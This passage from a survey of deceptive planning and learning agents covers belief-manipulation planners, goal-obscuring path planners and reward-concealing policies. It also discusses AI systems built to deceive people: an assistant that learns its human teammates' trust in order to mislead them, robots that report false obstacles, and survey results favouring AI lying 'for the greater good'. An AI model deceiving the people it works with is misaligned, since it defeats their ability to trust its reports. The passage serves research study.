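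A weak alarm can justify a minor response that doesn't depend on knowing the goal. If missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as having a brief conversation, a 0.4% chance justifies talking to the passenger, though not closing the terminal. But responding takes up guards' time, and a deceiver can exploit that. Masters and colleagues suggest that one agent could loiter as a decoy to hold the observer's attention while a second went to the real goal.

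## Planning to give another agent a false belief

An intruder who loiters to hold the guards' attention wants them to believe that nobody else is around. That belief is not about where the intruder is going, so a planner that only tracks the probabilities of goals cannot represent it. Epistemic planning can, because its goals may describe what someone knows or believes as well as what is true. Bolander and Andersen (2011) named the approach in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*.

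### The marble in the box

Bolander and Andersen use a story from a psychological test of whether children understand what other people know and believe. Sally has a basket with a marble in it, and Ann has an empty box. Sally leaves the room, and Ann moves the marble to the box. Suppose Ann planned this, and her goal is for Sally to believe the box is empty when it is not.

A state in epistemic planning consists of one or more possible worlds, one of which is the real one. For each person, arrows lead from each world to the worlds that the person would consider possible there. People believe whatever is true in every world their arrows lead to. An action consists of one or more events, each with a precondition and an effect, and its arrows show which events each person thinks may be happening. To apply an action, the planner pairs every world with every event that could happen in it. A person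 has an arrow from one pair to another if they have an arrow from the first pair's world to the second's and from the first pair's event to the second's.

The model starts with one world, where the marble is in the basket, and everyone's arrows lead back to it. Once Sally has left the room, Ann's action has two possible events, "the marble moves" and "nothing happens". Ann can tell which one occurs. Sally suspects nothing, so her arrows from both events lead to "nothing happens". This produces two worlds. In the real one the marble is in the box, but Sally's only arrow from there leads to the other world, where the marble is still in the basket.

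| Step | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it may be | Is Ann's goal met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Basket | Basket | No |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Basket | No |
| Ann moves the marble | Box | Basket | Yes |
| Sally comes back | Box | Basket | Yes |
| Sally looks in the box | Box | No possibility left | Formally yes |

Sally also believes that Ann thinks the box is empty, because in the world Sally imagines, Ann's arrow leads back to that same world. If Sally had stayed in the room, she would have seen the marble move and her belief would have been correct. The planner therefore has to get Sally out of the room before Ann moves the marble.

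The last row of the table shows a fault in this way of updating beliefs. When Sally sees the marble, the planner deletes the only world she considered possible. With no worlds left, she believes every statement by definition, including that the box is empty, so the planner would treat her as still deceived after she had found the marble. To avoid this, a model needs rules for how people revise false beliefs. Bolander and Andersen acknowledge that realistic planning with beliefs would require such rules.

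Their version of the story avoids the problem because it deals only with knowledge. All arrows run both ways, so a person always considers the real world possible. When Sally leaves, she knows that Ann may move the marble, so afterwards she isn't sure where it is. Their planner can therefore aim to leave Sally unsure where the marble is, but it can't aim to give her a false belief.

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) allows one-way arrows, so agents can have false beliefs. In its example, a father collects a birthday present from the post office, and his daughter must not find out that he has it. Anyone in the same place sees him wrap it, while anyone elsewhere believes that nothing is happening. If the daughter is at home, he therefore has to wrap it at the post office.

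### Secrets, feints and other false beliefs

Research on deceptive agents often runs together three aims that a belief-based goal can keep apart:

- Hiding a goal: the observer does not believe that the agent is pursuing its real goal.
- Causing a false belief about a goal: the observer believes that the agent is pursuing a decoy goal.
- Causing any false belief: the observer believes something untrue, whatever it is about.

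A successful feint achieves the first two aims, while an agent that leaves the observer unsure achieves only the first. An agent can also cause a false belief without hiding its goal. For example, an assassin may know where the convoy is going but wrongly believe that the VIP is travelling in it.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which need not actively mislead anyone, from deception, and conclude that a deceptive plan always obfuscates. This is true of false beliefs about goals but not of the empty convoy. (They also attach Masters and Sardina's labels the wrong way round, using "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing something false.)

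In philosophy, deceiving someone is commonly defined as intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver believes is false. The biological definition that Wagner and Arkin used for their robots does not require intention. For a planning program, a workable test of intention is whether the false belief is part of the goal or necessary for the plan to succeed. A planner that maximises the probability the observer assigns to a decoy goal passes this test. So does a planner whose reward depends on what the observer believes, if it chooses a feint because the false belief increases its reward.

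The father's plan does not pass, because he only needs his daughter not to know about the present. The plan leaves her with the false belief that nothing has happened, but it would work just as well if she merely had no idea what he was doing.

A k-ambiguous plan, one whose signals fit at least k candidate goals, is harder to classify. In Kulkarni and colleagues' framework, the set of states that the observer considers possible always includes the real one, as in Bolander and Andersen's model of knowledge. An observer who believes only what is true in every state in the set cannot be wrong. Their examples show what this means in practice:

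- In the port, the informant cannot tell whether the crate on the ship is old or new. The informant believes that it is one or the other, which is true. The port has kept a secret without deceiving anyone.
- In the 12-action block plan, an observer who used the cost formula would consider a decoy goal most likely and might well believe in it. But the search only checks that all three goals remain possible, and it would have accepted the plan just as readily if the formula had favoured the real goal. The false belief is an accident, so the plan is not deceptive by the definition that requires intention. It would be if a designer had picked it from several ambiguous plans because it made a decoy look most likely.
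- In the kitchen, the robot asks a person to stir so that they will not see which ingredient it picks up. Someone who knew the reason would probably keep an eye on the robot, so the plan needs them to believe that it just wants help. This is deception, although the false belief is about the request and not about the ingredient.

Ambiguity alone is therefore not deception under this definition, though an agent may have to deceive someone to achieve it.

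### Why full models can defeat a planner

Possible worlds can represent fine distinctions between beliefs. For example, Sally might believe the marble is either in the basket or in Ann's pocket, while Ann is unsure whether Sally has thought of the pocket. The drawback is that no program can always determine whether a plan exists.

Bolander and Andersen proved this by showing that a planning problem can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape is represented by a world, and arrows for two agents alternate along the row of worlds to keep the cells in order. Each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is a state in which the machine has halted. A program that could always tell whether this goal was reachable would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A planner that tries longer and longer sequences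 of actions will eventually find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

Their proof needed either a third agent or goals that refer to common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). Aucher and Bolander showed in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) that two agents are enough, even if the actions change beliefs but not facts.

Many deceptions do not need the full model. Bolander reports that the problem becomes decidable if the preconditions of actions mention only facts, as they do in the marble story. The known upper bound on computing time still grows exponentially with each extra level of belief in the goal. With some simple actions, such as public and private announcements, the problem is only NP-complete, about as hard as many scheduling problems.

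### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) represents each belief as a single yes-or-no fact instead of using possible worlds. "Sally believes the box is empty" is one such fact, and "Ann believes that Sally believes the box is empty" is another, up to a depth of nesting that the user sets. The program then adds side effects to each action to keep the beliefs consistent. For example, if Ann tells Sally that the box is empty, the action also deletes the fact that Sally believes it is full. An ordinary planner can solve the resulting problem.

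Letting a planning agent lie requires only removing a precondition from its announcement action. A truthful announcement that a door is open has the precondition that the door is open. Without that precondition, the agent can make the announcement even when the door is closed.

In one test, agents walk along a corridor and make statements that everyone in the same room and the neighbouring rooms will believe. The goal is for some agents to end up believing the truth and others a falsehood. Every plan the program found had eight actions, but the number of facts depended heavily on how deeply beliefs about beliefs were nested.

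| Agents | Depth of nesting | Facts | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.13 s |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.82 s |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 59 s |
| 5 | 1 | 62 | 0.17 s |
| 5 | 3 | 2,262 | 4.8 s |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | Out of memory |

Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need a depth of only one or two. Ann's goal has a depth of one. A depth of two allows false beliefs about beliefs. In their Grapevine test, for example, agents move between rooms, and only those in the same room hear a statement. One goal is for an agent to believe a second agent's secret while the second believes that the first doesn't.

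On Grapevine, they compared their program with EFP 2.0, a planner that uses possible worlds. With four agents, a belief depth of one and four conditions in the goal, their program took 0.47 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes. Removing irrelevant facts by hand cut EFP 2.0's time to 100 seconds. With eight conditions, EFP 2.0 reached the one-hour limit, while their program still took less than half a second. But greater depth has little effect on EFP 2.0's running time, so their program's advantage would shrink or reverse for deeply nested beliefs.

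The faster method cannot represent either-or beliefs. It can record that Sally considers both the box and the basket possible, but not that she has ruled out everywhere else. In *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018), Huang, Fang and colleagues built a planner that handles such beliefs directly. They also criticised the translation into ordinary planning for producing only fixed sequences of actions and for assuming that everyone sees every action. Muise and colleagues' 2021 version removes both limits.

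In all of these planners, the person who writes the model has to specify how the target will react, which is the least certain part of a deception. Agents in the corridor believe whatever they hear. In Grapevine they believe a statement only if they have no opinion about it yet, and then never change their minds. Muise and colleagues' planner can make belief depend on whether the listener trusts the speaker, but it assumes control of everyone's actions, so Ann's plan can include Sally leaving the room, and Sally will not look in the box unless that action is in the plan. The planner also treats belief as all or nothing, so it cannot rank lies by how likely they are to work.

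### A model of the target's mind

A deceiver can instead predict the target's reaction using a theory of mind, a model of what the target believes and wants and how it reasons. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) describe such an agent in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. Its design resembles the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program stores what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. They combine this design with parts of two theories of how people deceive in conversation, Information Manipulation Theory 2 and Interpersonal Deception Theory. They use the resulting model to analyse exchanges between a deceiver and its target, and explain how to implement the model in a programming language for agents.

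In the marble story, a model of this kind could let Ann mislead Sally without saying anything false. Suppose Ann believes that Sally thinks full boxes are always locked. Ann puts the marble in the box and leaves the box unlocked, and Sally concludes from this that it is empty. But if Ann is wrong about how Sally reasons, leaving the box unlocked achieves nothing or even prompts Sally to look inside. Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider likewise escaped more often when it knew more about its opponent.

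*Learning to Lie* (2026) describes an AI assistant that learns its model of the targets instead of starting with one. Three people and the assistant answer trivia questions as a team, and the people do not know the assistant is working against them. The assistant uses reinforcement learning to model how their trust changes during the game, then uses that model to mislead them. It therefore learns part of what the corridor problem assumes, since a false answer only does damage if the team accepts it. But a model of trust covers much less than a theory of mind, which would also include the beliefs and reasoning that lead someone to a particular wrong answer.

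### Lying to a teammate

A planner may also have a reason to mislead a teammate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati came to this problem through work on explanation. A robot's plan can look wrong to a human teammate who understands the task differently. The robot can explain itself by correcting the person's understanding until they agree that the plan is the best one available. Sreedharan and colleagues call this reconciling the robot's and the human's models, and note that the same techniques can be used to lie.

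Suppose a robot in a damaged building takes a detour because rubble blocks the corridor, but its teammate's map shows the corridor as clear. The robot can explain the detour by telling the teammate about the rubble. If it has some other reason that would take too long to explain, it could report rubble that isn't there, and the teammate would still accept the detour. A program that searches for the shortest message that makes its plan acceptable will sometimes produce a false one, unless its designers allow only true messages.

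In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) stress that an agent can tell such lies without malicious intent, including when it is cooperating with the person. The agent also need not have misunderstood what people want, because designers can build a program to lie on purpose.

Researchers used a thought experiment to test how people feel about AI lying, according to ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019). They recruited 147 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants considered a team that had to search every location on one floor of an earthquake-damaged building, and the survey compared their reactions to human and AI teammates. Overall, participants had a positive view of an AI lying for the greater good. The researchers also concluded that an AI could invent, falsify or obscure information to achieve team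 performance that would otherwise be impossible.

The participants judged a lie in an imagined emergency, where its good purpose was part of the story, and nobody had lied to them. In Dragan and colleagues' study, the twelve people whom a robot arm actually tricked trusted it less afterwards, although they were its opponents, not its teammates. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss the ethics of such lies by comparing the AI and its teammate to a doctor and a patient. The comparison suits cases in which one side knows much more than the other, but patients also have to decide whether to believe the doctor next time.

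Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, asked people in the United States about AI systems that might have to be dishonest as part of a job. Attitudes towards these systems partly resembled attitudes towards dishonest humans in the same roles. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied how people perceive deceptive output from language models. Users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. A planner that repeatedly lies to the same teammate would have to allow for both effects, because each lie can change how readily the teammate believes the next message.

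## Learning agents that conceal their reward function, from 2021

The planners in the last section need a written description of every action and its effects, but a reinforcement-learning agent can learn what its actions do by trial and error. Its reward function defines its goal, so to hide the goal it has to hide the reward function. Liu and colleagues defined this problem in 2021. Their observer knows the candidate reward functions but not which one is real. The agent tries to earn as much of the real reward as it can while making it hard for the observer to identify the real function. For a driver in Paris with three possible destinations, each candidate function rewards arriving at a different one.

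Liu and colleagues use Q-values rather than having the agent maximise a weighted sum, (1 − ω) · reward + ω · deception. They point out that the two terms of the sum have different magnitudes, which makes ω hard to choose. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. The agent first calculates or learns a separate set of Q-values for each candidate reward function, as if that candidate were the real one.

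### Keeping the observer undecided

Their first method, the ambiguity model, measures how far the agent's moves so far have departed from the best moves for candidate i:

Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

The sum is over the moves, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in state s. A move that is optimal for the candidate adds zero, and any other move adds a negative amount. If all candidates start out equally probable, the observer gives candidate i the probability exp(Δᵢ) / Σ exp(Δⱼ). The agent then picks the action that gives these probabilities the highest entropy.

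On a map with deterministic outcomes and no discounting, the formula gives the same probabilities as the cost formula with β = 1. Q-values scale with the rewards, so doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the differences between Q-values, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 2.

Some moves keep the observer undecided without getting the agent anywhere, so the model needs a rule to exclude them. An action's gain for a candidate is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the agent's previous move. The agent considers only actions that have no negative gain for the real goal. When it calculates the entropy for an action, it also leaves out any candidate for which the gain falls below a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set to zero in their tests. (The published formulas contain two slips. One asks for the lowest entropy where the text describes the highest.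 The other adds the Q-value of the agent's first move to every gain, which would make nearly all gains positive.)

The grid from the first section shows how the model selects actions. The real goal, A, is two squares west and four north of the start, and B is four east and six north. Each step has a reward of −1, and the agent has already taken three steps north.

| Next move | Q-value, A | Q-value, B | Gain for A | P(A) | Entropy |
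| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | −3 | −7 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| West | −3 | −9 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits |
| East | −5 | −7 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| South | −5 | −9 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

South is as ambiguous as north because it is equally wasteful for both goals, but its gain is negative, so the agent goes north. On the next move only west has a positive gain for A, so the agent turns and walks to its goal. This is the route from the earlier sections that is both shortest and strongly deceptive, and the agent has found it by choosing one move at a time.

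With more candidates, the agent may zigzag as it tries to keep all of them plausible. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples with four destinations, dropping the implausible ones removed most of the zigzagging. The agent gave up one decoy at each of three turns and took a shorter path.

Liu and colleagues describe both of their methods as having no explicit model of the observer, but the ambiguity model uses a naive observer's probabilities. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) argues that ambiguity works against any observer, since no recognition method can distinguish two candidates using moves that suit both equally. This applies to exact ties, such as the step north in the table. Without a tie, the entropy depends on the formula, and a different observer may be less confused.

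### Acting without apparent purpose

The second method, the irrationality model, makes the agent look as if it has no purpose at all. It borrows its central idea from Masters and Sardina's cautious recogniser, which loses confidence when an agent wastes effort for every goal. The irrationality of the moves so far is

IM = 1 − max Δᵢ

where the maximum is over the candidates. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

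(1 − α) · Q′ + α · IM

Q′ is the action's Q-value for the real goal, rescaled to range from 0 to 1 across the available actions, and α is the weight on irrationality.

In the grid example, north and west each have a Q′ of 1 and an IM of 1, so both score 1 for any α. South has a Q′ of 0 and an IM of 3, so it scores 3α. At α = 0.3 the agent continues towards A, and at α = 0.5 it turns back. West raises the probability of A to 0.88, but the model scores it the same as north because each is efficient for at least one goal, so the deception comes from wasted moves rather than well-chosen ones.

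Taken literally, the formula would also keep the agent walking south for as long as the map allowed, because each wasted step adds as much irrationality as the last. The agents in the tests did reach their goals, so the program must have limited this somehow.

### Programs and people as observers

Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 40 path-planning maps, with three or five candidate goals, and on ten Pac-Man maps. They measured deception with Masters and Sardina's simulation score, which is the probability the observer assigns to the leading decoy minus the probability it assigns to the real goal, averaged over the path. They used a naive recogniser as the observer.

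| Agent | Mean simulation score | Standard deviation | p, compared with honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 | |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 | −0.009 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |

The last agent appears as "0.6" in the results, but the design gives its α as 0.5. The result for ambiguity would not be statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. However, the test treated the scores as unrelated samples even though all four agents ran on the same 50 maps, which may have hidden part of a real difference.

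Every mean is below zero, so on average the recogniser still gave the real goal a higher probability than any decoy. The average includes the end of the path, where the goal is obvious, so even a path that hides the goal well can score below zero. On the grid, the route four north and two west scores −0.29, although it hides the goal for as long as any path can, while going west first scores −0.93. A tie scores zero, so an agent that aims for ambiguity cannot be expected to score above that.

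The most deceptive agent also took the longest paths. At α = 0.5, some paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model produced shorter paths than either irrationality agent, and Liu and colleagues suggest it may be the better choice when the real reward matters more.

They also tested the path-planning agents on 69 people recruited online, who were told that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partial paths, cut off at 25, 50 or 75% of their length, and estimated how likely each destination was. At 25%, their accuracy was close to chance, even for the honest agent. Overall, people had more trouble identifying the deceptive agents' destinations than the honest agent's, and the difference was larger with five possible destinations than with three.

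The one exception was on maps with three goals, where participants who had seen 75% of the path were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity agent than about the honest one. The difference was less than three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of it to noisy data. Even so, the study found no benefit from ambiguity at that point, when an ambush party would have the most information.

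Early in the honest agent's path, participants on average thought a decoy more likely than the real goal, presumably because the warning led them to expect a feint. The deceptive agents still misled people 75% of the way along their paths, by which point the program had recognised their goals. Since every participant had received the warning, the study cannot show how much of this came from suspicion and how much from people being slower than the program at comparing distances. Participants also had little at stake, since they were paid a flat four dollars.

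### Learning without a model

For the path-planning maps, Liu and colleagues calculated Q-values by value iteration, which repeatedly goes through every state of a known model until the values settle. An agent without such a model has to estimate Q-values from its own experience. Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity model works badly for such agents. The original tests had not shown this problem, even though their Pac-Man agents learned by trial and error.

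The ambiguity model trains a separate learner for each candidate goal, and each learner practises going straight to its own goal. Its Q-values are therefore accurate along efficient routes but poor elsewhere. A deceptive path usually runs between those routes, where inaccurate Q-values lead the agent to choose moves that neither hide its goal nor bring it closer. Sometimes the agent never reaches its goal.

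Lewis and Miller's repair, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains all the learners together on the deceptive path itself. At each step:

1. Each learner proposes a move towards its own goal.
2. DEAM discards the proposals that do not bring the agent closer to its real goal.
3. It calculates the entropy that each remaining move would leave and picks one at random, favouring high entropy.
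4. Every learner records the move, together with the reward that its own candidate would have given for it.

The random choice in step 3 matters early in training, when the Q-values are still wrong. If one learner's Q-values are large, the other learners' proposals look very bad for its goal, so they seem to reveal a lot and have low entropy. DEAM would then keep choosing that learner's own moves, and the rewards it earned from them would make the imbalance worse. The randomness prevents this and fades as training proceeds. Because DEAM compares only one proposal per goal, it works when the possible moves form a continuous range of speeds and directions, but the best move may not be among the proposals.

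On the 40 path-planning maps, DEAM's paths cost about 1.1 times as much as the honest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map. DEAM hid the goal about as well as the version with a perfect model. It settled on a path after about 70% of training, which lasted 2.4 million steps with three goals and 3 million with five. The older ambiguity model had not settled by the end.

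In a second set of tests, where agents could move at any speed and in any direction, the older method looked the most deceptive near the end of the path. Lewis and Miller explain that this was only because it often failed to reach the goal. Deception scores therefore mean little without success rates, because an agent that fails to arrive does not reveal its destination.

They also repeated Nichols's test in which a pirate tries to reach the goal before the agent does.

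| Agent | Captured |
| --- | --- |
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity, with a perfect model | 57.1% |
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity, learned without a model | 79.5% |

DEAM's advantage over honesty is only about ten percentage points, less than half the gain from deception in Nichols's own test. Lewis and Miller identify two kinds of deceptive move that do more harm than good. Some lower the pirate's confidence in the real goal without changing its first guess, so the pirate keeps heading for the real goal while the agent loses time. Others make the pirate believe in a decoy that lies on its way to the real goal. To avoid both, the agent would have to track the pirate's position, as Nichols had suggested.

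### New maps without retraining

DEAM still needs retraining for every new map and set of goals, but the policy that Fatemi and colleagues trained in 2024 does not. They used a graph neural network, which attaches a list of numbers to each place on the map and repeatedly updates it from the lists of neighbouring places. After four rounds, each list reflects conditions up to four steps away. Since the update rule is the same everywhere, the network can run on a map of any size.

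They trained one policy for exaggeration and another for ambiguity on six grids, three of 8 by 8 squares and three of 16 by 16. The start, the real goal, a single decoy and the time limit changed at random between episodes. The agent earned a bonus for deception only on its first visit to a square, so it gained nothing by going in circles. It lost all its bonuses if it did not reach the real goal in time. Because the time limit varied, the policy learned to go straight to the goal when time was short and to use any spare time for deception.

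A user can therefore set the level of deception by changing the time limit. On a larger, unfamiliar grid, the agent took the shortest path when it had no spare steps, and made wider detours towards the decoy as its spare steps increased from 30 to 60 to 90. The same policies steered an agent through a simulated forest where it could see only the trees around it. When Fatemi and colleagues switched the decoy partway through, the agent sometimes followed an S-shaped path, first towards the old decoy and then towards the new one.

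The agent uses more than local information, because each place it sees comes with its distance to the real goal and to the decoy. On the grids, this is the shortest-path distance, which can't be calculated without the whole map. Fatemi and colleagues used straight-line distances, which require no knowledge of the obstacles, only in the forest.

The evidence for transfer consists mostly of example paths on new grids, with starts and goals chosen by hand to show the policies at their best. The paper does not report how often a recogniser or a person named the wrong goal. Its bonus for ambiguity compares distances rather than probabilities, because the original measure made training difficult, so the bonus has the same weakness as the distance measure in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*.

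### Observers who reconstruct the reward

All these agents try to hide a goal during a single journey, but some observers have much longer to watch. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers who patrol to protect animals. The rangers' reward function reflects where the animals are, and poachers can work this out by watching the patrols. They can do so with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It needs no list of candidates, and it uses complete journeys, including their destinations.

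Chirra and colleagues argue that agents designed to deceive over one path, including the ambiguity model and DEAM, reveal their reward function over many paths. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, likewise found that methods designed for a single journey lose their effect on an observer who learns between journeys.

Adding noise is an obvious way to conceal a reward function. Differential privacy, a standard technique for protecting data, adds enough random noise to a calculation that small changes in the input hardly affect the result. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested eight differentially private learning algorithms on 24 small grid worlds. They gave the observer the grid and the trained policy, then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards. The reconstruction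 error did not depend on how strict the privacy setting was.

Chirra and colleagues explain that differential privacy offers the wrong kind of protection. It makes two nearly identical reward functions hard to tell apart, so a poacher may not learn whether a place has a value of 3 or 3.1, but the poacher only needs to know which places matter most.

Random patrols have a similar weakness. An older algorithm, maximum entropy intentional randomisation, makes the policy as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a minimum. If rangers can visit one of three places, with values of 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm sends them to each with a probability proportional to exp(λ · value), where a lower minimum reward means a lower λ. At λ = 0.1 the probabilities are nearly equal (0.30, 0.33 and 0.37), but each is exp(0.1) times the one before. An observer who knows the frequencies accurately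 can therefore rank the places by value and tell that the middle one is halfway in value between the others.

Chirra and colleagues prove a general version of this. The policy with the highest entropy for a given minimum reward also maximises λ · reward + entropy for some λ. The most widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent maximises such a sum, so it finds a reward function that would produce the same policy. An earlier theorem shows that two reward functions that produce the same policy in this way rank all possible policies in the same order. The observer therefore learns the true ranking unless the minimum reward is so low that the agent acts at random.

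The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. In practice, ten recorded runs in three of the test environments were enough to reconstruct a reward whose optimal policy earned almost as much real reward as the true optimum.

Radar engineers have worked on a related problem. A cognitive radar adjusts its signals to maximise a utility function, which a hostile target can infer by probing the radar. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) describes a radar that alters its responses to prevent the target from reconstructing the utility. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds a masking coefficient between 0 and 1. At 0 the responses do not change, and at 1 the true utility is barely consistent with them. The radar looks for the smallest change that achieves the chosen level,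 because larger changes reduce its performance.

### Rewarding the wrong places

Chirra and colleagues' own method, Max Misinformation, has the agent mislead the observer rather than act at random. It gives the agent an "anti-reward" for behaving unlike an optimal agent, and maximises this while keeping the expected real reward above a minimum that the user sets. One version of the anti-reward is −log π\*(a | s), where π\* is a nearly optimal policy, so actions that are less likely under that policy receive a higher anti-reward.

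In their example with values of 1, 2 and 3, the anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. Suppose the rangers need an average value of at least 2. They could always visit the place worth 2, or divide their time equally between the places worth 1 and 3. Both patrols earn an anti-reward of 2.15, so the method ranks them equally. Yet the first would suggest to a poacher that the place worth 2 is the most valuable, and the second that the other two are equally valuable.

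This version of the anti-reward is effectively the negative of the reward. If π\* maximises a weighted sum of reward and entropy, the expected total anti-reward is a constant minus a multiple of the expected reward, even in longer tasks. The method then determines how much reward the agent gives up, but not what false impression it creates. Other versions, based on how often an optimal agent visits each place, can distinguish between patrols that earn the same reward.

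Max Misinformation protected the reward function much better than random patrols did. On randomly generated MDPs, the correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards was 0.98 for random patrols and between 0.43 and 0.77 for three versions of it. The method's advantage over differential privacy is less clear.

| Environment | Differential privacy | Max Misinformation, −log π\* | Max Misinformation, visits |
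| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The table shows the same correlation in a separate comparison, where lower values mean better protection. The version based on −log π\* did slightly better than differential privacy, and the version based on visits did clearly worse. The stronger argument for Max Misinformation is that the user can set a minimum reward, whereas with differential privacy the same amount of noise produced very different rewards across runs.

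Chirra and colleagues also tried two observers designed to expect deceit. Both divided the places the agent had visited into clusters and reconstructed the reward from a single cluster. One picked the cluster at random, and the other picked the one where the agent had spent the most time. Both did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But these strategies were simple, and a better-informed observer could run Max Misinformation on various possible reward functions and see which one produced the observed behaviour.

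### Three false impressions

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues let the designer choose what the observer should get wrong. Like the linear programs of Savas and colleagues, their planner works with the expected visits x(s, a), though later visits count for less. It maximises the expected reward plus one of three terms:

- Diversionary deception aims for any false conclusion. It adds β · Σ (x − x\*)², where x\* is the honest agent's pattern of visits, so it rewards behaving differently from an honest agent.
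- Targeted deception aims for one particular false conclusion. It subtracts β · Σ (x − x′)², where x′ is the pattern of visits that the designer wants to imitate.
- Equivocal deception aims to make a real and a false goal look equally likely. It subtracts β times the squared difference between the total visits to each.

The weight β also limits the loss of reward. In diversionary deception, the planner can always choose the honest policy, which earns no deception bonus. It therefore chooses another policy only if the bonus is at least as large as the reward it gives up. The bonus is at most β · (Σ x\*² + 1 / (1 − γ)²), where γ is the discount factor, so the loss is also at most this amount. The other two kinds of deception have similar limits, also proportional to β.

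Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated computer network with five agents, some real and some decoys. Each could wait, defend itself or reset while an attacker tried to break in. The attacker watched 500 runs of 500 steps each, reconstructed the rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, and attacked the agent that seemed most important. When the agents did not use deception, the attacker chose a real one at least 99 times out of 100. The table shows the second of two scenarios for each kind of deception. The last column follows from the limits that Kim and colleagues calculated.

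| Deception | β | Attacks on a real agent, of 100 | Reward kept | Reward guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 99.07% | 67% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.90% | 98% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 34 | 99.98% | 96% |

Across both scenarios, the lowest share of reward kept was 98.04%, for diversionary deception. The guarantee for this kind of deception is loose, since it would have allowed a loss of a third when the actual loss was under 1%. More deception sometimes worked worse. In the first diversionary scenario, the attacker never found the real agent at β = 0.4 but found it in 42 of 100 runs at β = 0.9. All the attackers assumed that the behaviour they saw was not deceptive, and Kim and colleagues leave the study of observers who expect deception to future work.

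### Why deception cost so little here

A 2% loss of reward is consistent with paths four times as long, because the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues' agents earned 10,000 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each ordinary step. If the shortest path takes 50 steps, an honest agent earns 9,950 before discounting, and one that takes 200 steps earns 9,800. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the second agent has kept 98.5% of the optimal reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep only about a fifth. The share of reward lost to the same detour therefore depends almost entirely on how much the designer cares about delay.

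The tasks differ as well. Kim and colleagues set the decoys' rewards at 1% of the real agents' rewards because the decoys exist only to deceive. With one real agent and four decoys, each decoy contributes about 1% of the total reward, so the network can change how its decoys behave and lose almost no reward, while the real agent carries on nearly as before. A lone vehicle has to make every feint itself, which takes extra time and fuel. A convoy could get closer to the network's figures by sending out decoy vehicles, but the network's percentages leave out the cost of providing decoys.

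## Games against observers who respond and adapt, 2023 to 2026

Like nearly all the observers discussed so far, the attackers in Kim and colleagues' simulated network took the behaviour they watched at face value. A path designed to deceive such an observer may fail against one who expects deceit, acts on a belief about the goal before the journey ends, or learns from earlier journeys. In Dragan and colleagues' study, constant exaggeration fooled all the viewers once, but by the sixth round it worked less well than ambiguity.

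Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, also object that many planners make deception itself the goal by including the observer's belief in their objective. In the paper's game, an attacker limits what its movements reveal so that the defender faces a dilemma, but the objective depends only on the outcome of the game.

### What an equilibrium requires

In a Bayesian game, one player has private information, here its real goal, and the other has only probabilities for it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

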